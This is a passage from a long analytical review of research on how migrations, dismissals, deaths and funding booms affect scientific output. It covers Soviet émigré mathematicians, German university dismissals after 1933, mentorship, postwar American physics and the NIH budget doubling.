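The evidence that exposed mathematicians moved to worse institutions is weaker. Borjas and Doran estimate that people who left a university that hired émigrés went to places with 91% fewer publications. But many émigrés went to elite universities, and most people who leave an elite university move down. Among those who moved, mathematicians whose work overlapped more with Soviet research did not have a clearly larger drop.

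### Students of émigrés and of Americans

Students whose doctoral adviser was an émigré later published about 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. Students of American advisers with full overlap published about 0.4 fewer if they graduated after 1992.

Students with an émigré adviser gained a fairly large 0.23 papers a year, but only 3% of students had one, so the average gain over all students is 0.03 × 0.23 = 0.007 papers a year. The other 97% had advisers with an average correlation of 0.09, so the average loss is 0.97 × 0.09 × 0.43 = 0.038 papers a year, more than five times the gain.

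Good students tend to find good advisers, which could distort both figures. Borjas and Doran therefore also compared students of the same American adviser before and after 1992. This reduced the estimated effect of full overlap from about 0.4 papers a year to 0.18. The average loss would then be about 0.016 papers, still twice the gain but much less certain.

### Did the total grow?

Borjas and Doran examined whether American mathematics as a whole produced more by forecasting what the Americans active before 1990 would have published without the influx. For the 1990s, they projected forward each person's career pattern from 1970 to 1991. For the longer period, they used their main estimates and removed the effect of overlap after 1992.

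| Papers per year | Forecast, 1992–1999 | Actual, 1992–1999 | Forecast, 1992–2008 | Actual, 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter | 5,062 | 4,015 | 3,880 | 3,351 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | 2,910 | 3,013 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 | 757 | 1,035 |
| All these Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | 7,548 | 7,399 |
| Émigrés in the US | – | 371 | – | 433 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 | 7,548 | 7,831 |

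If the émigrés had displaced nobody, output in the 1990s would have been 371 papers a year above the forecast. It was 236 a year below, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés filled a hole left by the Americans and did not greatly enlarge "the mathematics pie".

The case for nearly complete crowding out depends on the 1990s, because the longer period supports it less well. Over that longer period, the total was 284 papers a year above the forecast, equal to two thirds of what the émigrés wrote, and the shortfall among Americans was smaller than its standard error. Given the margin of error, the émigrés might have added nothing to the total or as many papers as they published.

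Both totals also leave out everyone who started publishing after 1989, so they don't show whether the influx attracted beginners to a subject or drove them away. In *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, Borjas and Doran (2014) report that new American PhDs avoided Soviet-style topics in their dissertations and that established mathematicians moved away from those topics. They interpret this as a sign that competition outweighed the benefit of new ideas. But mathematicians looking for a job have reason to avoid a crowded topic even when research on it is going well, so their choices are better evidence about career prospects than about what the field gained.

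### Posts, pages and readers

Crowding out on this scale is possible only if something researchers need is in fixed supply, and faculty posts nearly were. PhD-granting mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. The number in the 82 leading departments fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty posts in 1991–92, and unemployment among new PhDs reached an unprecedented 12%.

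Extra money might have created more posts. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and Harvard's president, Derek Bok, asked 54 foundations to help American mathematics absorb the newcomers, but all of them refused. Some of the Americans who lost out went to universities with heavier teaching loads, and others left for jobs such as quantitative analysis on Wall Street.

Journal space was also limited. If journals print a fixed number of papers, the total can't rise however much good mathematics people do. Better papers can still replace weaker ones, which should increase citations. From 1992 to 2008 total citations were 3.7% above the forecast, but this is also within the margin of error. Borjas and Doran see a weak case that slightly more interesting theorems replaced others. They add that a proof that went unpublished might otherwise have led to a more important one.

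Readers' time is the third limit, as in Chu and Evans's account of large fields, and more money does little to relax it.

Borjas and Doran tried to separate competition for jobs from competition for journal space by comparing 26 countries. Israel received 122 émigrés, Japan seven and China none. Exposed mathematicians tended to lose more in countries that took in more émigrés, with each émigré weighted by citations, and in countries whose mathematicians published more in international journals. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, these two factors explained about three quarters or more of the variation in losses, but ten countries are very few for such an analysis. Across all 26, they explained between 17% and 37%. In India, exposed mathematicians lost nearly as much as in the United States. Competition for journal space could explain that loss, but India received only eight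 émigrés, too few for competition for Indian posts to explain it.

### Soviet ideas did spread

Despite the losses, Americans did learn from Soviet mathematics. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, about it. Reshetikhin told him that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such questions. The share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990.

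Some of this happened because people moved. In *Immigration & Ideas*, Ganguli (2012) identified 809 Russian scientists in many fields who moved to the United States between 1992 and 2002. She matched papers the migrants wrote before 1991 with similar papers by colleagues who stayed. After the migrants arrived, American citations to their old papers rose relative to the matched ones. The increase was small, lasted only a few years and was weaker in mathematics and physics than in chemistry and the life sciences.

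In a later summary, *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?* (2014), Ganguli adds that the increase came mainly from papers that were already highly cited. Papers that Americans could already read in translated or international journals were also more likely to gain citations. The migrants seem to have drawn attention to work that was available but little known. More citations don't show that Americans produced more, so her results are compatible with Borjas and Doran's.

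The new ideas also led mathematicians to work in larger teams and specialise more. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, compared the three theoretical subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest with the three where they had been weakest, leaving out every paper with a Soviet author. Average team size rose from 1.34 to 1.78 authors in the first group and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the second. After adjusting for subfield and year, they found that teams had grown about 8% more in the Soviet-rich subfields. Authors in those subfields also specialised more, publishing in about 7% fewer topics relative to authors in the other group.

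Agrawal and colleagues see this as support for Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge hypothesis, since mathematicians in those subfields suddenly had more to learn. Competition for jobs might also push people to collaborate, but teams grew in the same way in Japanese journals, and hardly any émigrés went to Japan. This is good evidence that ideas changed collaboration, but not that output rose. Borjas and Doran gave every co-author full credit for a paper. If teams grew faster in the exposed specialities, dividing the credit among co-authors would make the losses there look larger.

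### Émigré chemists and American patents

The clearest evidence of a gain comes from an earlier migration. From April 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and 26 of the dismissed chemists, including some from Austria, went on to work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compared 60 classes of patents in which these émigrés worked with 106 in which only other German chemists did. Patents by American inventors rose 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

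The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom. To allow for this, Moser and colleagues also estimated the gain using the fields in which all dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, whether or not they later came to America. The estimate rose to 71%, but fell when they allowed for earlier trends in each class. Either figure is large for 26 people, and the émigrés may not have caused the whole gain, because younger German chemists were arriving in the same fields.

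Established American inventors, like the American mathematicians, did not benefit. Those who had worked more in the émigrés' fields became slightly less likely to patent. The growth came from newcomers, so a study that followed only established inventors would have missed it. About 35% more inventors entered the émigrés' classes each year than otherwise would have, and three quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes.

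### When newcomers add to the total

New mathematicians avoided the émigrés' specialities, while new inventors entered those of the émigré chemists. Moser and colleagues suggest that journal space and other resources were fixed in the mathematicians' case. The number of patents isn't fixed, so one inventor's patent doesn't take a place from another inventor. Jobs are a less convincing explanation, because many American employers in the 1930s refused to hire Jews. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. But the émigrés' American co-inventors increased their patenting most after 1940, when industry was expanding for the war, so jobs may have mattered later.

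The number of arrivals relative to the size of the field probably also mattered. A few chemists could introduce methods that many Americans then used, whereas hundreds of mathematicians arrived in specialities that already had experts. Those experts had less to learn from each additional arrival and faced more competition for the same posts.

Crowding out is therefore most likely when newcomers do the same work as existing researchers and compete with them for a fixed number of jobs and journal pages. A gain is more likely when newcomers bring skills that the field lacks, and when beginners who want to learn those skills can find work. A funder can change the result by creating a post for each newcomer, which removes the competition for jobs that did the most damage to young American mathematicians. If the 54 foundations had agreed to help, more of those mathematicians might have kept their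 research careers, although they would still have competed with the émigrés for readers.

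## German universities after 1933: losing teachers and losing colleagues

The émigré chemists who raised American patenting were a loss to the universities they left. In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government dismissed about 15% of the researchers at German universities, including Albert Einstein and the mathematicians Richard Courant and John von Neumann. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals to measure how senior scientists affect the people around them. He found that doctoral students did much worse after their departments lost eminent professors, but found no such effect on the professors who remained.

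### Why the dismissals work as an experiment

Good students seek out good professors, and good professors like to work near one another. The students of good professors would therefore tend to do well even if their professors taught them nothing. To measure what the professors contribute, an economist needs a case in which students lost their teachers for reasons unrelated to research.

A law of 7 April 1933 removed civil servants who had at least one Jewish grandparent, along with people the government considered politically unreliable. It exempted some groups at first, such as those who had fought at the front in the First World War, but many of them left anyway. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger counts 41 dismissals among Germany's 224 mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin 5 of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Losses also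 varied within universities. Göttingen lost 40% of its physicists but none of its chemists, according to *Peer Effects in Science* (2008), an early draft of Waldinger's work on colleagues.

The 41 mathematicians made up 18% of the profession, but their papers had drawn 47% of its citations. When the education minister, Bernhard Rust, asked the mathematician David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics in Göttingen was doing without its Jewish influence, Hilbert replied that there was really no mathematics there any more.

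Universities took years to replace the people they had lost. The dismissed professors were entitled to pensions, and the German states did not want to pay both a pension and a successor's salary. Late in 1934, the physicist Max Wien complained that 17 of 100 chairs were vacant, when ordinary retirements would have left two or three.

Waldinger compares how results changed after 1933 in departments that lost people and departments that didn't. The affected departments had been larger and better on average, but this doesn't distort the comparison if the difference was stable. Nazi policies that applied to every university don't distort it either. The method assumes that the two groups would have developed in parallel without the losses, and Waldinger found that they had done so before 1933.

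He could also separate the effect of losing good professors from the effect of losing professors in general. He rated each professor by later citations to the papers they published from 1925 to 1932, and each department by the average of its professors. For example, a department with three professors rated 1, 2 and 3 has an average of 2, which falls to 1.5 if it loses the best one and rises to 2.5 if it loses the weakest. In ten departments the average rose after the dismissals, even though students there had fewer teachers.

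### What the students lost

Waldinger studied 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates at German universities before the war. The table shows his estimates of how much students gained when the quality of their department's professors was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | All students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
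| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at a little more than half the average for all students. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the students who suffered most had been working with highly cited professors. Waldinger also ruled out the possibility that they suffered only because each remaining professor had more students.

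Selection is a much smaller problem here than in an ordinary comparison of universities. Among students from the ten best departments, 25% became full professors, compared with 12% of other students, but those departments also attracted the best students. The dismissals changed which professors a department had, while many of its students stayed the same. Students typically spent about three years on a dissertation, so most of those who graduated in 1934 or 1935 had already started when their professors left.

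Part of the measured effect may come from differences among the students rather than the loss of teachers. The average student changed university once, and after 1933 the most able may have left Göttingen or stopped going there, so that later graduates of the affected departments were weaker to begin with. Waldinger's results did not change when he excluded Jewish students, many of whom fled, but this does not account for movement among the other students.

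Disruption is a more serious concern than selection for students who were already writing their dissertations, because losing a supervisor halfway through is different from having a less eminent one from the start. A professor in exile was also less able to help a former student win a German chair. The estimates therefore measure everything students lost with these professors, including their contacts, not just the quality of their teaching.

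### The colleagues who stayed

The professors who kept their posts seem to have lost much less. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that the number or quality of a scientist's colleagues in the department affected how much that scientist published. Losing even the most eminent colleagues made no detectable difference.

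The evidence is stronger on the quality of colleagues than on their number. Yuki Onozuka's Japanese review of the paper, *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka, 2012), gives the main estimates, six for each effect and two of those for each subject. In five of the six estimates for quality, professors with better colleagues published slightly less, the opposite of what we would expect if eminent people helped those around them. All six estimates for number are positive, but none is statistically significant.

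In mathematics, each additional colleague was associated with 0.032 more papers a year. The mathematicians who stayed had published an average of 0.27 papers a year in leading journals before the dismissals, so at that rate losing one colleague would have reduced their output by about an eighth. The margin of error runs from a small gain in output to a loss of nearly a third, so a moderate benefit from having more colleagues is still possible.

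Other changes could have hidden a loss. Vacant chairs could have encouraged ambitious people to publish more, although Waldinger reports in the draft that professors in affected departments became no more likely to hold a chair. Those who stayed may also have gained laboratory space or research money, the reverse of what happened to American mathematicians, who lost posts when Soviet ones arrived. A small gain in resources could have cancelled out a small loss of ideas. The remaining professors may also have had to take over teaching, but that would have reduced their output and made the dismissals look more harmful.

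### Why students suffered and colleagues did not

In a summary of his findings on both groups, also titled *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger attributes the difference to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their university. An established professor could discuss a problem by letter or at a conference with someone in another city, but a student who lost a supervisor had fewer people to ask.

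Co-authorship figures support this explanation. Only 3% to 5% of the professors' papers had a co-author from the same department. Even in chemistry, where 76% of papers had more than one author, few of the co-authors were professors in the same department. Many were probably assistants or students.

The two studies also cover different lengths of time. Waldinger could follow students for the rest of their careers, but the remaining professors only until 1938, five years after the first dismissals. Onozuka notes that this may be one reason Waldinger found no effect from losing colleagues. A professor might work for several years on projects begun with a colleague's advice and run short of ideas later.

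### Scientists and buildings

When scientists are dismissed, their department loses the papers they would have written, so its output can fall even if the remaining professors work as well as before. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) measured this loss and compared it with the damage that bombing did to universities in the Second World War.

When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. This suggests that universities found buildings much easier to replace than scientists. It doesn't show that a university should always spend on people before laboratories, because 10% of a department's scientists and 10% of its physical capital may not have cost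 the same amount.

The dismissed mathematicians were 43 on average in 1933, so most would have reached retirement age by the late 1950s. Any shortfall after that must have come from the people the departments hired or trained later. A department without leading scientists may attract weaker applicants, and its own students may become weaker professors. Damage to students can therefore reduce research a generation later, even if the remaining colleagues are no less productive at the time.

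### When eminent life scientists die

Co-authors depend on one another more directly than other colleagues in a department do. In his 2008 draft, Waldinger estimated that losing an average co-author reduced a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The effect came entirely from scientists who had written together in the four years before the dismissal. This result isn't in the abstract of the published version, so it deserves less weight than the others.

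Better evidence comes from American medicine. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; final version 2010) examined what happened to the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It matched these co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had not died. Nobody could have predicted the deaths, so they could not have influenced the co-authors' choice of collaborators.

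The co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8%, with each paper weighted by its journal's standing. The fall became clear after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing. It was smaller but still present when Azoulay and colleagues left out papers written with the dead scientist, so unfinished joint projects can't explain all of it.

Each eminent scientist in the data had an average of 47 co-authors, so a fall of 5% to 8% in the co-authors' output is equivalent to losing all the work of two to four co-authors. An eminent scientist's contribution to other people's research can therefore equal the output of several ordinary researchers, in addition to the scientist's own papers.

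Azoulay and colleagues think the co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas. Those who worked on the most similar topics lost 12.2% of their output, and losses were larger when the dead scientist had been very highly cited. Co-authors at the same institution lost no more than those elsewhere, which fits Waldinger's finding that sharing a department mattered little. Connections to the committees that award federal research grants made no clear difference either.

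Losses were larger for younger co-authors and became undetectable for those more than 25 years into their careers. Like the German results, this suggests that researchers depend less on any one senior person as they become established. The dead scientists' former trainees did not lose more than other co-authors, but all the co-authors already held faculty posts, so the study shows little about supervision during a doctorate.

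### The outsiders who came in

Losing a leading scientist can hurt collaborators but create opportunities for outsiders. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied whole subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, who died at an average age of 61. They identified each subfield by using a computer program to find papers on topics similar to the scientist's recent work, whoever had written them. They then compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

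Collaborators published fewer papers in the affected subfields after the death. Azoulay and colleagues report in the working-paper version that papers by everyone else increased by 8.6% on average. The increase came from scientists new to the subfield rather than from the dead scientist's established rivals. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

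Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that eminent scientists had used their influence over grants and journals to keep others out. They think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a leading figure on that person's own subject. Consistent with this, entry was greatest where the dead scientist had been especially accomplished. Fewer outsiders entered when the scientist's surviving collaborators formed a close-knit group or held positions that let them limit access to funding or journals.

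A scientist with many good ideas can therefore make collaborators more productive and also discourage others from trying a different approach, because competing with that scientist is hard. When such a person dies, the subfield loses those ideas and gains new ones from people who had stayed away.

We can't tell from the 8.6% alone whether research as a whole gained. Collaborators were publishing less in the subfield, and the newcomers might have written equally good papers on something else. The high citation counts suggest that many newcomers made valuable contributions, but their old subfields may have lost out as a result. The finding also doesn't imply that a subfield would have been better off without its leading scientist, since newcomers could build on that scientist's discoveries.

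Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to every science. Most biomedical researchers work in small, fairly independent subfields, where one person can dominate. Patterns of succession may differ in pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or in particle physics, where hundreds of people share the same instrument.

### How many trainees can one mentor serve?

If eminent mentors are valuable to students, it seems sensible to give them more students. Waldinger drew roughly this conclusion when he told Times Higher Education that the best policy was to have large doctoral programmes in a few strong universities, as Germany had before the war.

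His evidence shows that students benefit from strong departments, but it is a poor test of how many students a mentor can supervise. He counted everyone studying mathematics in his student–teacher ratio, and only about 8% of them completed a doctorate. Most of the others became schoolteachers. Lecturing to a larger class takes much less additional time than supervising more dissertations.

*The role of mentorship in protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used a database of mathematicians and their doctoral supervisors, and measured the mathematicians' success by how many students they later trained themselves. Students of supervisors who trained few people went on to train 37% more students than expected. Among supervisors who trained many, students from the first third of the supervisor's career trained 29% more than expected, but students from the last third trained 31%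 fewer than expected.

The decline over a mentor's career may occur because busy mentors eventually have too little time for each student, because older mentors lose touch with new subjects, or because the most ambitious students choose younger supervisors. Students were not randomly assigned to mentors, so selection could explain much of the pattern. The number of students someone trains is also only a rough guide to the quality of their research.

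Even if the whole decline came from lack of time, taking more students might still be worthwhile. If a mentor doubled the number of students and each became 31% less productive as a result, together they would still produce 38% more than the smaller group. Additional students raise the total as long as the benefit they get from this mentor, compared with learning elsewhere, is greater than the existing students' loss.

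What mentors teach may matter as much as how much time they spend teaching. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi studied nearly 40,000 scientists, comparing students of mentors who later won prizes with students of mentors who had similar records but did not win one. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win a prize or reach similar distinction. The most successful students worked on their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors.

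Ma and colleagues suggest that these mentors passed on an unwritten skill for outstanding research, which would include what this report calls research taste. Selection is a strong alternative explanation. Able students may have recognised the better mentors years before those mentors won prizes, and people who choose their own topics may have been more talented from the start. Prizewinners can also nominate their former students for prizes. The German dismissals provide better evidence that mentors matter, but they can't show what students gain from them.

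*Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that people whose mentors had larger groups were more likely to leave academia. Those who stayed performed better than people from small groups who stayed.

The better performance could be a composition effect. Suppose two groups each train ten equally able people equally well. If the small group keeps its best six and the large group keeps only its best three, the average person who stays in the large group will look more successful, even though nobody there learned more. Large groups may also attract stronger applicants. To find out which group size trains people better, a researcher would need to compare similar applicants, including those who later left.

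## Two American booms: physics after 1945 and biomedicine after 1998

After the Second World War, American physics departments all had to train many more students at once, and they changed how they taught. Half a century later, American biomedicine grew quickly because Congress nearly doubled the field's main research budget in five years. Both booms ended abruptly and left young researchers competing for too few jobs or grants.

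### The growth in physics doctorates

In the 1930s, the number of physics doctorates that American universities awarded each year was on course to double every 18 years. Between 1945 and 1951, it doubled every 1.7 years (Kaiser 2012, *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*). Part of this growth was recovery from the war, when many students had left for military service or wartime research. But by the mid-1950s, universities were awarding as many physics doctorates every two years as they had from 1861 to 1929. The number of universities awarding them rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

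Veterans filled the classrooms first, many with government support. Enrollment surged again after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. American officials and journalists were already repeating a claim that the Soviet Union trained two to three times as many scientists and engineers each year as the United States. The figure came from a careful report by Nicholas DeWitt, a Harvard researcher, but the figure covered degrees in engineering, agriculture and health and left out science and mathematics. In physics, DeWitt's tables showed the United States ahead by two to one.

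The claim still helped persuade Congress to pass the National Defense Education Act in 1958. The act paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, at a time when universities awarded only about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

Physics recruited these people from a narrower part of the population than before. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) notes that women earned about a sixth of American undergraduate physics degrees in the 1930s but only about 4% after the war. A field that turns away able people has to accept weaker candidates to reach a given size, so the narrower recruitment probably made the expansion less effective.

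### From discussion to calculation

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles, gives only the probabilities of different results, and physicists have argued since the 1920s about what this implies about the world. *Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser, 2020) describes how American universities stopped teaching this argument. In the 1930s, Robert Oppenheimer taught about two dozen students at a time at Berkeley, and questions of interpretation took up nearly 20% of his lecture notes. By the mid-1950s, first-year graduate courses typically had 40 to 60 students, and those at Berkeley and MIT had more than 100.

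Exams changed too. Graduate students at Caltech kept shared notebooks about their oral exams, which show that examiners in the 1930s asked about the physical meaning of the theory. In 1953, a student who had studied its paradoxes complained that this "was of no use in the exam", which consisted of standard calculations. By then, essay questions were also disappearing from written exams at several leading universities. When Stanford admitted ten to twelve physics students a year, its professors wrote notes on each student's oral exam. They stopped as the yearly intake rose to 30 or more, and considered true-or-false exams to reduce the marking.

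The number of students also affected what professors could research. In the early 1950s, Berkeley dismissed a young theorist even though his department chair considered his research and teaching more than adequate. His work on quantum field theory was too difficult to divide into doctoral projects, and the department had more than 200 graduate students who needed projects.

Kaiser thinks that the content of teaching changed, but not that teaching became easier or worse. Students became better at calculation and spent less time on what the calculations meant. Textbooks of the 1950s and 1960s set beginners problems that would have defeated leading physicists a decade or two earlier.

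### Did larger classes cause the change?

Class sizes and teaching styles changed in the same years, but so did many other things. Physicists had spent the war on urgent practical projects, and from 1953 industry hired more new physics PhDs than universities did. Either of these could have made physicists impatient with philosophy.

Kaiser's best evidence against these explanations comes from lecture notes for courses taught at different universities in the same period, mostly the 1950s. Courses with three times as many students spent about a fifth as large a share of their time on interpretation. Lothar Nordheim had directed physics research at a wartime nuclear laboratory, but when he taught a dozen students at Duke University in 1950, he discussed the puzzles of quantum mechanics from the first lecture. Freeman Dyson, with nearly three times as many students at Cornell, told them he would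 not follow the textbook closely because it had too much philosophy in it.

The notes Kaiser cites come from only about nine courses, and he warns against treating the ratios as precise. He often had to estimate a class's size from the number of doctorates its department awarded four or five years later, though the estimates matched the real figures where he could check. Large departments may also have attracted teachers who preferred calculation. He found no sign that graduates who took industrial jobs had come from the more practical courses.

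Changes over time support his explanation. Kaiser and his assistants classified all 6,261 homework problems in 33 American textbooks published between 1949 and 1979. About 10% of the problems asked for an answer in words while enrolments were growing, compared with almost 50% in books published soon after enrolments collapsed. At Stanford, the yearly intake fell from 37 in 1969 to 16 in 1972, when 40% of the problems on the main exam included short-answer or essay questions, nearly double the earlier share. Comparing a department with itself rules out lasting differences between large and small departments, but not the cultural changes of those years, which may have made both students and teachers more interested in open questions.

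Physics enrolments also surged in Britain and the Soviet Union, where textbooks contained few discussion problems until the surge ended. France, West Germany and Austria had no large surge, and their textbooks kept long chapters on interpretation. American fashions alone can't explain this pattern, although European physicists' stronger philosophical traditions may also have contributed to it.

A comparison of two American textbooks is a weaker test. Leonard Schiff's, from 1949, introduced the main equation of quantum mechanics on page 21, while David Bohm's, from 1951, reached it on page 191 after a long discussion of concepts. Reviewers praised both, but Schiff's became the standard text. Large classes favoured its collection of problems, but Bohm's book may also have suffered because he lost his post at Princeton and left the country after refusing to name suspected communists to Congress.

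Together, the comparisons make a good case that large classes pushed teachers towards work they could mark quickly. They don't show how much physics lost as a result, because nobody knows what the students would have discovered with a different education.

### Too much to read

The new physicists published a great deal. *Physics Abstracts*, which summarised the world's physics papers, printed 4,090 summaries in 1948, more than 10,000 in 1954 and more than 84,000 in 1971. The leading American journal, the *Physical Review*, grew from under 5,000 pages in 1951 to more than 30,000 in 1974. Its editor, Samuel Goudsmit, advised subscribers to tear out the articles they wanted and throw the rest away.

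Officers of the American Physical Society resisted dividing the journal for years because they feared physics would break into specialties. When they let members subscribe to only half of it in 1965, just 45% kept both halves. In 1970 the journal split into four. Many physicists had therefore stopped following physics as a whole, which supports the objection that Chu and Evans's large subjects are collections of smaller ones.

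### The collapse around 1970

Physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen 47% by 1980, compared with 8% for all subjects. The Defense Department had begun to doubt that basic research was worth the money, and campus opponents of the Vietnam War objected to military funding. The government also stopped exempting graduate students from military service, then cut spending on defence and education.

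The number of physics jobs fell faster than the number of students. Until the mid-1960s, more employers than applicants registered with the placement service of the American Institute of Physics. By 1968 there were nearly four applicants for each advertised job, and in 1971 there were 1,053 applicants for 53 jobs. The service did not list every vacancy, so the true ratio was probably less extreme, but physics did go from a shortage of applicants to a shortage of jobs.

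Economists explain such cycles with the "cobweb" model. A shortage of scientists raises their pay, so more students enter the field. By the time they finish years later, there may be too many scientists, in which case pay falls and fewer students enter. Kaiser prefers to compare the physics boom to a speculative bubble, in which exaggerated claims about a shortage attracted money, which then attracted students.

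A second boom supports his comparison. In the 1980s, the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, projected that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. The agency had estimated the supply of scientists but ignored the demand for them. Physics doctorates rose almost to their earlier peak, then fell 26% between the 1990s and 2002. A National Research Council panel later concluded that nobody had accurately forecast supply and demand for scientists.

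### Doubling the biomedical budget

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *Doubling Down* recounts that supporters in both parties argued that research would reduce the economic cost of disease and help the life science industry. Members of Congress had proposed doubling the budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five.

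Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) report in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences* that the budget grew by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices. Biomedical research costs rose faster than other prices, so the amount of research the budget could buy grew by only 66%. The budget then almost stopped growing, and by 2007 rising research costs had reduced its real value by 10.9%.

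The table covers R01 grants and their equivalents. R01s are the main NIH grants for a scientist's own project, and getting one is usually what allows a young biomedical scientist to run their own laboratory.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people never funded before | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Their success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from people funded before | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
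| Their success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| Total grants awarded | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |

In 2006, the NIH awarded fewer of these grants than in 1998, although its budget was almost twice as large. One reason is that the average new award rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006, before adjusting for inflation. If a laboratory's output grows more slowly than its budget, as in the studies that Mongeon and colleagues reviewed, the NIH might have gained more papers by giving smaller grants to more scientists.

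### Why applications rose when money ran short

The overall success rate fell from about 30% in 2003 to 21% in 2006. If the number of applications had stayed the same, the cut in awards alone would have reduced the rate to about 25%. The rest of the fall came from an 18% increase in applications.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain why scientists apply more often when their chances get worse. If a scientist needs one grant to keep a laboratory open, and each proposal has an independent 20% chance, submitting two instead of one raises the chance of getting a grant to 36%. But when many scientists do this, everyone's chances fall further, and they all spend more time writing proposals and have less time to review other people's. In 2003, 51% of successful new projects won funding with their original proposal. By 2007 only 28% did, and the others had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project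 by about a year.

The NSF ran into the same problem. To try to save scientists time, it raised the average award by 72% between 1997 and 2006. The larger awards probably attracted more proposals, and the success rate fell from 30% to 21%. Successful scientists submitted an average of 2.2 proposals per award, up from 1.7.

### Later independence and more postdocs

The average age at which scientists received their first R01 grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Scientists aged 35 or younger received 22% of the grants in 1980 and 3% in 2005. Most of this trend came before the doubling, so Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame the doubling for it, but they criticize the NIH for not using its large budget increase to reverse the trend.

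The number of postdoctoral researchers had also been growing for years. The life sciences had 54 for every 100 tenured professors in 1987 and 77 in 1999. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in biology grew by 18% and the number of senior life science faculty by 13%. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad, which let laboratories expand before American universities could train more people. In the 1970s, about three quarters of postdocs had found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected at most 20% to 30% of the additional postdocs in the 2000s to find academic research jobs.

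In 2014, four senior biologists, Bruce Alberts, Marc Kirschner, Shirley Tilghman and Harold Varmus, argued that this was a fault in the whole system. American biomedicine relied on students and postdocs for most of its laboratory work, which made sense only if the field kept growing rapidly. If a professor trains ten people over a career and the number of professorships stays fixed, only one of the ten can become a professor. The biologists recommended employing more permanent staff scientists, paying postdocs more and making budgets predictable. Many trainees find useful work in industry, but a professor who needs cheap labour has little reason to tell them how few academic posts there are.

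### What the money bought

Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that the doubling had sped up discovery, though scientists generally believed it had. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing steadily after 1999. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, who compared scientists who had narrowly won NIH grants between 1980 and 2000 with those who had narrowly missed them. Winning a grant had only a small effect on how much scientists published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists.

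Neither result shows that the money was wasted. Without the doubling, the number of papers might have grown more slowly, and paper counts do not measure improvements in quality. Unsuccessful applicants may also have found other funding, which would make an NIH grant look less important than it was.

The case for NIH spending is stronger in research on patents. Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and their co-authors compared research areas that received more or less money because of quirks in the NIH's funding rules. They found that each additional $10 million in grants led drug and biotechnology companies to take out roughly two to three more patents.

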